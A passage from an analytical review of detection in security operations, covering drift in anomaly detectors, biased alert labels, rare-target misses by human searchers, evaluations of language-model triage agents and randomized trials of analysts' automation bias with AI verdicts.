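They report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than those of an earlier method. In one test, they trained a model on 2007 traffic from Kyoto University, adapted it with data from 2011 and tested it on data from 2011 to 2014. This is a reasonable test of later use because most of the test years come after the adaptation data.

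Mousavipour and colleagues' other test moved from a 2017 dataset to a 2019 one in which only 0.65% of the records were normal. To balance the classes, they generated synthetic records, which made up about 98% of the normal traffic they used. The test is therefore weak evidence of how real harmless traffic changes.

### Updating continuously

Some systems learn continuously from new activity instead of waiting for a drift alarm or a monthly retraining. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents one for activity logs from individual computers, and treats a user's move to a different work environment or the installation of new software as drift. The system processes the logs in short time windows and updates its model after each one. It assesses whether new behaviour is suspicious separately from whether it is unusual, and stores new behaviour that did not seem suspicious so that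 it raises fewer false alarms about it later.

This requires no labelled attacks and no analyst time for retraining. Ying and colleagues report improving precision over earlier systems by 30% for time windows, 54% for whole activity graphs and 29% for individual items within them. The benchmarks included simulated attack campaigns, so these gains may differ in an office with real staff and far fewer attacks. Higher precision also does not necessarily mean that a system misses fewer attacks.

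Updating a baseline slowly prolongs false alarms about new but harmless habits, but updating it quickly may teach the tool to treat misconduct as normal. Ying and colleagues describe a related "discrimination paradox" in choosing which past behaviour a system should keep learning from. To leave malicious behaviour out of its training data, the system would already need to be able to detect it, which is what the training is for. If it cannot, it may train on that behaviour and become worse at detecting it.

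Information from outside the logs can help with this choice. For example, a manager can confirm that a department has changed its hours, but asking takes time and the manager may not know what each employee is doing.

### Late and one-sided labels

Experiments on retraining usually supply correct labels as soon as the detector needs them. In practice, as Alam and colleagues explain, suspicious files wait in queues for automated analysis, and human analysts are even scarcer than machines. Until the labels arrive, the detector keeps missing whatever it could not recognise. Labels for insider theft may take even longer if the first sign is a client's complaint or a competitor's suspiciously similar product.

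Labels are also one-sided, because analysts mostly investigate alerts. Suppose a tool raises alerts on 75 of 100 malicious user-days, and analysts identify all 75 correctly. The other 25 stay in the records as ordinary activity. If the team retrains on these records, it trains the tool to treat those 25 days as harmless. If the team calculates the detection rate from the same records, it gets 75 out of 75, or 100%, when the true rate is 75%.

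The team has much better information about false alarms than about missed attacks. Analysts investigate the alarms, mark them harmless and can use them to retrain the tool. The next version will probably raise fewer alerts about similar activity, including any that is malicious. The team can't use a missed attack to correct the tool unless somebody discovers it another way.

This problem is less severe in malware detection because a file can be retested months later, when other antivirus products may recognise it. In IT operations, a missed fault often becomes obvious when a service stops working. But an employee who copies client files may leave no such evidence, and the log entry will look no more suspicious a year later.

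A team can reduce the bias by investigating some events that raised no alert. Cases just below the threshold take the least effort to search, but the team also needs a random sample to find attacks that the tool scores as completely normal. At one missed attack per 7,900 user-days, as in the earlier example, an analyst who reviewed 50 user-days each working day would need more than seven months to find one.

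## Errors of people and of machines in controlled tests

An analyst who has to read 7,900 user-days to find one missed attack may overlook it when she reaches it. Psychologists have studied this problem with pictures instead of logs and found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants were surprisingly bad at spotting the tools when few pictures contained one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across a range of tasks, the share of missed targets has risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

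People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from the clutter, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the detection rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The sensitivity d′ measures how well a person separates targets from everything else, and the criterion c measures how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. A baggage screener who catches 90% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If c rises to 0.76 and d′ stays the same, she catches only 70% of weapons, but her false alarm rate falls to 2%. In 1,000 bags with ten weapons, she would miss two more weapons and raise nearly 80 fewer false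 alarms. The stricter criterion would be better if all errors were equally serious, but at an airport missing a weapon is worse than raising a false alarm.

A meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare with searches where about half the pictures contained one. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable effect on sensitivity. A security team makes a similar change deliberately when it raises a tool's threshold, whereas Caruso and colleagues suggest that people may make it through implicit learning.

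People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray baggage screening, reports that people then look at fewer objects in each image.

The size of the effect depends on feedback. The criterion moved further in studies that told people after every picture whether they were right, probably because nearly all those messages confirmed that nothing was there. Many real searches give no such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think that laboratory studies may overstate the effect. They also found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts. People who classify items one at a time without feedback can shift the opposite way and start to include milder cases as a category becomes rarer.

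None of this research tested analysts reading logs, but it suggests a second way that a change in staff habits could hide attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 user-days, the change cut the share of alerts that were real from 4.3% to 1.1%. If analysts respond to rarity as people did in these experiments, they will also dismiss a larger share of the real alerts.

### Professionals and tired eyes

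Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that these screeners also missed rare targets. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to a news summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, although the radiologists may also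 have been more careful in a session set up for research.

People seem to miss much rarer targets even more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to see, and players had little to lose. Still, an attack of a wholly new kind is about as rare as a target can be, so people may be weakest on the attacks missing from a tool's training data.

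Not every study finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Covert tests at real checkpoints are separate evidence because they measure the whole checkpoint, not only one person's search.

Tiredness can't be the whole explanation for why people miss rare targets more often. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two features at once, one of which appeared more often than the other. They missed the rarer one more often and took longer to find it, although tiredness should affect both. Older experiments on vigilance, or sustained attention, also suggested that people are more likely to miss rare signals. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas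 a screener can look at an image until she decides to move on.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it increased false alarms. A security team could try this by planting simulated attacks among its alerts, but it would then spend more time on harmless alerts.

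### Employees who report phishing emails

People have a better chance against fraudulent emails, because many of them may receive the same message. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran a long field experiment in a large organisation, in which employees reported suspicious emails to the security team. They found that the reports led to fast detection with little extra work for the organisation, and that employees kept reporting over time. Employees normally see only the emails that the filter has let through, so the team can learn from a correct report what the filter missed.

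This can work even if most employees notice nothing. If n people receive an email and each reports it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 100 recipients has a 5% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 99.4%. A filter that misjudges the email will probably misjudge all 100 copies. But if a criminal writes only to the accountant, the chance of a report is 5%, and it depends on the person he is trying to deceive. The experiment therefore supports reporting more strongly as a defence against mass campaigns than against an attack on one person. It does not compare employees and filters on the same emails.

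### Agents that investigate one alert at a time

Language-model agents have a task closer to an analyst's. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 related to the attack and 1,022 harmless. For each alert, an agent searched the stored logs for surrounding activity, then dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning.

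| Approach | How the agent decides | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next step | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Answers its own checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

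The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from Self-Refine's F1 score and false alarms and the study's total of 602 misses. The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

These rates are a weaker guide to real break-ins than they seem. All five approaches used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and newer models may do better. The attack was also mostly noisy reconnaissance, in which the intruder guessed web addresses and scanned a WordPress site for weaknesses. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts.

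An agent that sees one alert at a time can't know this, and at a real company broken links would trigger the same rules. But even the worst approach escalated 67 attack alerts, so an analyst would have had plenty of chances to find the intruder. The test is more useful for showing why the agents dismissed so many others.

### When a search finds nothing

The agents usually dismissed an attack when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in that situation, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Of the 602 misses across the five approaches, 211 followed investigations that found no records.

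An empty search result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Tsegai and colleagues saw this in a second scenario, where they tested their own agent system. An intruder was guessing web addresses, each different from the last. The agent searched for the exact address in the alert, found only the alert itself and dismissed it. A search for the machine that sent the requests would probably have revealed the whole series.

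Dismissing an alert after an empty search is usually correct, which makes the fault easy to overlook. Investigations without records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, so 82% of those dismissals were correct. Dismissal rates for harmless alerts differed by no more than 2.8 percentage points between investigations with and without records.

The researchers separately logged searches that the server rejected and searches that ran but found nothing. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

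This is an association, and attacks that leave few traces might cause both the empty searches and the dismissals. However, one comparison suggests that missing records themselves contribute to dismissals. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended without records more often.

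The researchers' own system, AIDA, may dismiss an alert only if it finds a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly enough. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The improvement may come more from the instructions than from the number of agents. The first agent's instructions include warnings that an empty search is not evidence that the activity is harmless, and that for scanning attacks the alert itself is often the only sign. Nearly every attack in the test fits that description. On a subset of 300 alerts, this agent alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA still did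 well in the second scenario, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts, but both scenarios belong to the same family of datasets.

### Misses that the agents shared

All five approaches missed 26 of the attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been

$$225\times0.404\times0.511\times0.516\times0.542\times0.702\approx 9$$

The approaches therefore shared nearly three times as many misses as they would have if their results had been independent. All five also caught the same 32 attack alerts, compared with about 4 expected under independence.

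Direct-Prompt missed 91 of the 225, but only 26 of those were missed by all five approaches. A team that escalated every alert flagged by any of the five would miss only those 26, but it would also receive 143 false alarms.

The overlap may come from the shared model, or some alerts may be harder than others. WordPress scanning accounted for 20 of the 26 shared misses. Only two of the 26 had a harmless counterpart in the logs that differed only in the time and a process number. AIDA caught 23 of the 26 using the same model, so those 23 misses were avoidable with that model.

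Different models can also share errors. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the 300-alert subset with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller open model. Each missed four attacks and raised one false alarm, and their verdicts differed on two alerts, so they shared four of their five errors. Independent errors would hardly ever overlap this much. The two models had the same instructions and search tools, and probably misclassified the same ambiguous alerts.

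Other models behaved differently in the same system. Gemma4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attacks. A team that wants a second opinion from another model has to measure how often the two are wrong about the same alerts, because choosing models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors will differ.

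### The comparison with analysts in SIR-Bench

Amazon Web Services reports much better results for its own investigation agent. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) replayed variations of 129 patterns from past incidents in controlled cloud environments, which gave 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms.

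Begimher and colleagues compare this with figures of 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts. The human figures are a general range from operational data, and no analyst judged the 794 test cases under the same conditions as the agent. This difference could bias the comparison in either direction. Operational records leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so they may overstate how many attacks analysts detect. But analysts at work have little time and see mostly harmless alerts, whereas 60% of the test cases were attacks. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed far fewer cancers when half the cases were positive, and analysts might also miss fewer attacks when attacks are more common.

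The mix of cases in the test also inflates the agent's precision. At the stated rates, 84% of its escalations in the test were real. If only 4 in 100 alerts were real, as in the earlier worked example, its precision would be about 13%.

The false alarm figure is uncertain. The results for the four types of incident imply a rejection rate of about 68.6%, or around 100 false alarms instead of the reported 85. The detection figures don't have this discrepancy.

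The agent was weakest at rejecting false alarms about malicious files, at 47.8%. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to missing records, because the cloud logs do not show which programs run inside a machine. Missing records were associated with accepting false alarms here, but with dismissing attacks in the study by Tsegai and colleagues. The kind of error an agent makes when it lacks evidence probably depends on its instructions and on how suspicious the alert looks at first.

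Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, used investigations from working security teams, which brings the test closer to real work. A group of specialised agents had a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same search tools. They describe this rate as a share of the alerts that the system classified as not worth acting on, so it is hard to compare with other studies. The dataset also records the teams' final decisions. If those served as the correct answers, an agent that caught an analyst's mistake would have been marked wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their system can be sensitive to distribution shift and to incomplete information from its tools.

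### Random lapses and repeated errors

A fixed malware classifier gives the same file the same score every time, so if it misses a file once, it will miss it on every later scan and on every computer that runs the same version. Many human misses look more like lapses. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that people looking for a letter T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of targets in plain view. They cite an earlier experiment in which missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it when the same display came up again.

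Two screeners who each miss 30% of weapons would both miss only 9% if their misses were independent. But when weapons are rare, both screeners need stronger evidence before they report one, which may be one reason why two people searching together did no better than one person alone in the experiment on remedies.

Some human misses also repeat. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, compares two kinds of display that people saw twice. For one kind, people missed a target both times on 4.8% of displays, about what chance would produce. For the other, the figure was 17.8%, mostly because they overlooked the same target again. A person who doesn't know what a new attack looks like would presumably miss it on a second reading too.

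Language-model agents are less consistent than a fixed classifier. Amazon ran its test ten times, and the overall rates had a standard deviation of one to three percentage points. Agents using the same model also reached different verdicts on the same alert when they searched differently. Their errors, like people's, can be partly random and partly shared.

People and agents even miss things in similar ways. People look at fewer objects when they expect to find nothing, and four of the five approaches in the alert study retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The causes are probably different, because each agent started afresh with every alert and so could not learn from a run of harmless ones. That should protect it from the rare-target effect, although no experiment here tested this by varying the share of attacks.

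There is less evidence on workload than on rarity. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies in which analysts missed attacks and grew tired as alerts multiplied, but their own test included no people. An agent doesn't tire, though it can use up its permitted searches. A team might combine analysts and agents so that each catches what the other misses, but this works only while they make different errors. An analyst who sees the agent's verdict first may accept its mistake.

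People can also get information that the logs don't contain, for example by phoning the accountant's manager. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts stay ambiguous without such information, and propose giving agents access to job roles, approved maintenance and records of planned changes. This would help if the accountant's trip had been recorded in a system, but somebody would still have to phone about a trip that was arranged informally.

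## Trials of analysts who see an AI verdict

When an AI agent's verdict is right, an analyst who checked it and one who accepted it without checking give the same answer. A trial of automation bias therefore needs cases where the AI is wrong and a comparison group of analysts who don't see its verdict. Few security trials have both. Microsoft ran one on its own product, an agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious.

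### Twenty-five emails with two planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports results for 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each analyst had to classify 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the message text, lists of links and cleaned attachments. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders judged 11 malicious.

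Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The Control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on every email, with a short explanation. The emails that the agent had classified as malicious came first.
- The Blind group (59) had the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an agent had set it.

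The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To create a missed attack, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached the explanation from a harmless one. A message impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

Each queue contained one missed attack and one false alarm. The other 23 verdicts were correct, four of them "malicious" and 19 "non-malicious". The agent's precision and detection rate were therefore both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The Aware group read in its instructions that "malicious" verdicts were 80% accurate and "non-malicious" verdicts 95% accurate.

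### More attacks found per minute

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. This figure assumes that the agent makes no errors, that about 12% of emails are malicious, and that the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, so analysts read only the rest. The Aware group actually read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the figure from the part of the queue that the agent had flagged. The two rates are

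$$\rho_{\text{Aware}}=\frac{\pi\,\alpha}{T_{\text{Aware}}},\qquad \rho_{\text{Control}}=\frac{p\,h}{T_{\text{Control}}}$$

Here π is the agent's precision, α is the share of correctly flagged attacks that analysts confirm, p is the base rate, h is the Control group's detection rate, and each T is the average time per email.

Much of the gain comes from the shorter queue. If 12% of emails are malicious, a queue of only malicious emails contains more than eight times as many attacks per email as the unfiltered queue. Bono compares the Aware and Blind groups and attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. With the planted error rates and 20% of emails being malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

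The formula doesn't include the agent's detection rate, so an agent that found half the attacks would score as well as one that found them all if their precision was the same. The measure is useful for planning staff time, but it doesn't account for attacks the agent misses.

The F1 score, which accounts for missed attacks, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93, assuming an error-free agent, and by 48%, to 0.77, with the planted error rates. Most of the improvement came from precision. The Control group wrongly called about a third of the harmless emails malicious, whereas analysts who read only flagged emails can raise false alarms only on harmless emails that the agent has flagged.

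The detection rate was 70% with the planted error rates and 79% in the Control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 percentage points and describes it as not statistically significant. The p-value of 0.497 implies a plausible range from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better. One of the trial's research questions gave 3 points either way as an example of an acceptable change. The trial was too small to show that the detection rate stayed within that range, so the conclusion that the gains came with no loss of protection is too strong.

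### When the agent missed an attack

The next table shows how analysts classified each type of email. The Control group saw the same types of email without a verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' answer | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| "Malicious", wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| "Non-malicious", correct | Non-malicious | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
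| "Non-malicious", wrong | Non-malicious | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent missed an email attack, 46% of analysts who saw its verdict also missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who did not see the verdict. Each analyst saw one such email, so these figures represent about 26 of 56 people and about 9 of 52. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The true effect could therefore be considerably smaller or larger, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

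Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept them without checking, and the Aware group did spend 53% more time on each malicious email. But the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

Signal detection measures help to explain the misses. On emails without a verdict, the Control group had a sensitivity d′ of about 1.3 and a criterion c of −0.3, meaning they called an email malicious on fairly little evidence. For emails that the agent had classified as harmless, the Aware group had a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of 0.5. The verdict hardly changed how well analysts could tell attacks from harmless emails, but they wanted more evidence before contradicting it.

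Some of that caution is reasonable, because 95% of the "non-malicious" verdicts were correct. The pay scheme also encouraged it. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they classified correctly and one for each harmless email, and their pay depended on both points and speed. Someone who copied every verdict would have earned 35 of 40 points very quickly. Calculated from group averages, the Control group's score was about 29 points and the Aware group's was about 33. The Aware group's total time was not significantly shorter, so most of its members evidently did more than copy the verdicts.

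The effect is still notable because it appeared in professionals doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did their usual kind of work.

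Part of the difference in the Microsoft trial may come from the order of the emails. The Aware group always saw the missed attack after the flagged emails, while the Control group could see it at any point. A miss rate for the Blind group could have helped separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't give one.

The planted errors may also differ from real ones. The agent had originally recognised all these attacks, whereas the attacks it misses in use are probably harder for people too. A real explanation would refer to the actual email, which could make it more persuasive or give the analyst a clue that something is wrong. With only 11 malicious emails from one company, a few unusual messages could have affected the results considerably. All the emails came from a single set, so the trial does not show what happens when criminals change their methods and the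 agent's error rate rises above what analysts have learned to expect.

### Closing benign verdicts unseen

If employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, the agent, with the trial's precision and detection rate of 80%, would find 94 attacks and raise 24 false alarms. It would classify the other 882 emails as harmless, including about 24 attacks. The table applies the trial's rates to these emails.

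| What the team does with the 882 emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | Harmless emails called malicious | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes them unseen | 0 | 0 | None |
| Reads them with the verdict | 13 | 120 | 27 hours |
| Reads them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

This section treats Bono's reading times as minutes per email. The trial report labels them as seconds, but five malicious emails at 2.8 each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 each add up to 50, close to the 50.5 the report gives for the full set.

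Microsoft's product already closes the emails that the agent considers harmless. Bono supports this because reading them takes a lot of time and adds little protection, since analysts who see the verdict usually agree with it. Analysts who read only the 118 flagged emails would need about five hours and would confirm 83 attacks. A team with no agent would need 39 hours to find about 93.

The scoring in the trial also favours closing the emails. Reading them with the verdict visible would gain 52 points (4 for each of 13 attacks) and lose 120 on false alarms. Ignoring reading time, the review is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. An ordinary gift-card scam may do less harm than that, but a stolen password that could give a criminal access to the payroll system seems likely to do far more.

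The argument from analysts' tendency to agree with the verdict is weaker, because those who saw it still caught more than half of the attacks that the agent had missed. That tendency is also a reason to hide the verdict from reviewers. They would then catch about seven more attacks, but they would also raise 180 more false alarms and take eight more hours.

The estimates of 13 and 20 are probably too high for real use. Malicious emails made up 20% of each queue in the trial but would make up less than 3% of the 882, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. If the agent's real misses are also harder to recognise, a review would catch even fewer. Both points support Bono's recommendation.

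Distribution shift is a stronger argument against letting the agent close emails that nobody has read. If a new kind of scam cut the agent's detection rate to 50%, 59 attacks would be among the closed emails, and the team would have no labels to show that the agent had missed them. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, and closing an unread email is such a decision.

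A team could close most of these emails and still have analysts read a random sample without the verdict. A sample of 100 would contain about three attacks if the detection rate were 80%, and about six if it were 50%. One sample would not be enough to tell the two rates apart reliably, but a series might be. Each sample would take about four hours to read.

Another option is to let the agent close only the emails it is surest about. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose escalating an alert when its probability of being malicious reaches

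$$t^*=\frac{C_{\mathrm{FP}}}{C_{\mathrm{FP}}+C_{\mathrm{FN}}}$$

C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Their rule also sends an alert to a person when the estimate is very uncertain. They tested the rule in a simulation with assumed analyst behaviour, so the test gives no evidence about how people would respond. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which are hardest to get for attacks unlike those in the training data.

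### AI summaries of real incidents

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, tested AI errors that arose naturally. It covered 18 Google analysts and 50 past incidents, such as malware infections and exposed passwords. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised the investigation notes for each incident.

Analysts compared the AI summaries with ones that colleagues had written at the time, and preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They reported factual errors in 42% of the AI summaries and 4% of the human ones, and missing details in 35% of the AI summaries. One AI summary implied that a security tool had blocked malware before it ran, but the first stage had run. One analyst mistook a human summary for an AI one and complained about its "hallucinations".

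In the next part, analysts edited 75 AI drafts. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts and typically changed about a quarter of the text. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons.

This supports using AI for first drafts, but it provides little evidence about automation bias. Kramer and colleagues did not count the errors that remained after editing, and a judge may prefer a clear summary that is slightly wrong. The original authors may also have been more rushed than the participants. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts could let errors through, and suggest regularly checking a sample of summaries.

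Checking a summary may also be easier than checking a verdict. The analysts had notes containing everything the summary should cover, while an analyst who doubts a "non-malicious" verdict may have to find evidence the agent never looked for. Editing an AI draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. One analyst valued writing the summary as a last check that no question in the investigation was left unanswered, and an AI draft could remove that check.

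### A vendor's tool and two alerts

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a larger trial. The alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two simulated alerts, either by hand or with a tool from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), analysts were 97% accurate with the AI tool and 68% accurate without it on the first alert, and 85% and 63% accurate on the second. Those with the tool also investigated the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives higher accuracies for the analysts without the tool, 86% and 81%, but these do not fit the alliance's headline gain of 22 to 29 percentage points.

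Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states that Dropzone supported the project without influencing its content, and that the alliance's own staff analysed the data. But the published results show only that the tool helped with two alerts. They include no cases in which the tool gave a wrong answer, so they cannot show whether analysts would have noticed the error.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, according to Virtualization Review. The article interprets this as a sign that analysts did not rely too heavily on the tool, but the evidence is weak because confidence had little to do with accuracy in this trial. The manual group was just as confident even though it was wrong about a third of the time.

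The alliance also presents the results as evidence that the tool protects against fatigue. The completeness of investigations fell by 29% between the first and second alerts in the manual group, and by 16% with the tool. However, people had done only one investigation before the second alert, and that alert may have been harder.

In Microsoft's other trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), 162 identity administrators were 48% more accurate and 43% faster with an agent that helps to manage access rules. The abstract has a similar gap, as it doesn't report how administrators handled wrong advice.

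### Confident answers and fluent explanations

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked non-experts to judge emails or network traffic, first alone and then with a language model, although some of the email group started with the model. With the model, people raised fewer false alarms on emails and missed fewer attacks in the traffic. They accepted its suggestions more readily when these sounded confident, whether or not they were right. The email study had 34 participants and the traffic study had 24, and each participant judged only a few cases. The model for network traffic had instructions to treat every event as potentially malicious unless convincing evidence showed otherwise, which may explain why people missed fewer attacks.

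*ContextBuddy* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for an assistant that suggests which information to check. Accuracy rose by 21.1%, but in a few cases analysts accepted a suggestion and made a worse decision.

How the tool presents its reasons may matter too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. They classified 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when they could see what would have changed the verdict, and 82% when a confidence bar came with an optional explanation. Novices tended to accept the written explanations uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the findings preliminary. Each person judged only four alerts per style, and nobody worked without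 AI advice.

The Microsoft trial also used short written explanations. It tested no other style, so it does not show whether another would have lowered the 46% miss rate.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a clinical experiment in which participants saw either all of an AI model's predictions or only some. Withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed cases. A security team that hides "non-malicious" verdicts should therefore measure what its analysts miss afterwards, especially if they can guess what a missing verdict means.

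In *EduPanel* (2026), a newer test with planted errors, experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 51% of the planted false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Experts often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own, so they did not always correct the errors they noticed.

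*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) proposes a security trial that would compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and vary the model's reasoning, sources and stated confidence. Researchers could also test the effect of distribution shift by letting analysts work with a reliable agent for several weeks and then introducing a kind of attack that it usually misses.

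## Security and operations software observed in use

In March 2020, European governments imposed Covid-19 lockdowns that sent millions of people home to work and study. This sudden change was a natural experiment for security tools, since researchers had not arranged it and there were records from before and after.

### How network activity changed in 2020

Feldmann, Gasser and colleagues (2020), in *The Lockdown Effect*, analysed traffic at a Central European internet provider with more than 15 million fixed lines, at three exchange points where networks pass traffic to each other, and on an academic network connecting 16 universities and research centres in Madrid. Traffic at the provider and the exchange points rose by 15–20% within about a week.

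The Madrid network is the most like an employer's of these, because its staff and students suddenly had to connect from off campus to systems they had used on campus. The median number of incoming connections per day doubled, and the number of outgoing ones fell by almost half. Incoming VPN connections rose to 4.8 times their earlier level, remote desktop connections to 5.9 times, and connections by SSH, which gives command-line control of a distant computer, to 9.1 times. People also connected at unusual hours. Web connections from Latin America peaked at three and four in the morning, Madrid time, probably because overseas students had gone home. A security tool with a February baseline would have trouble distinguishing such a student from someone using her stolen password.

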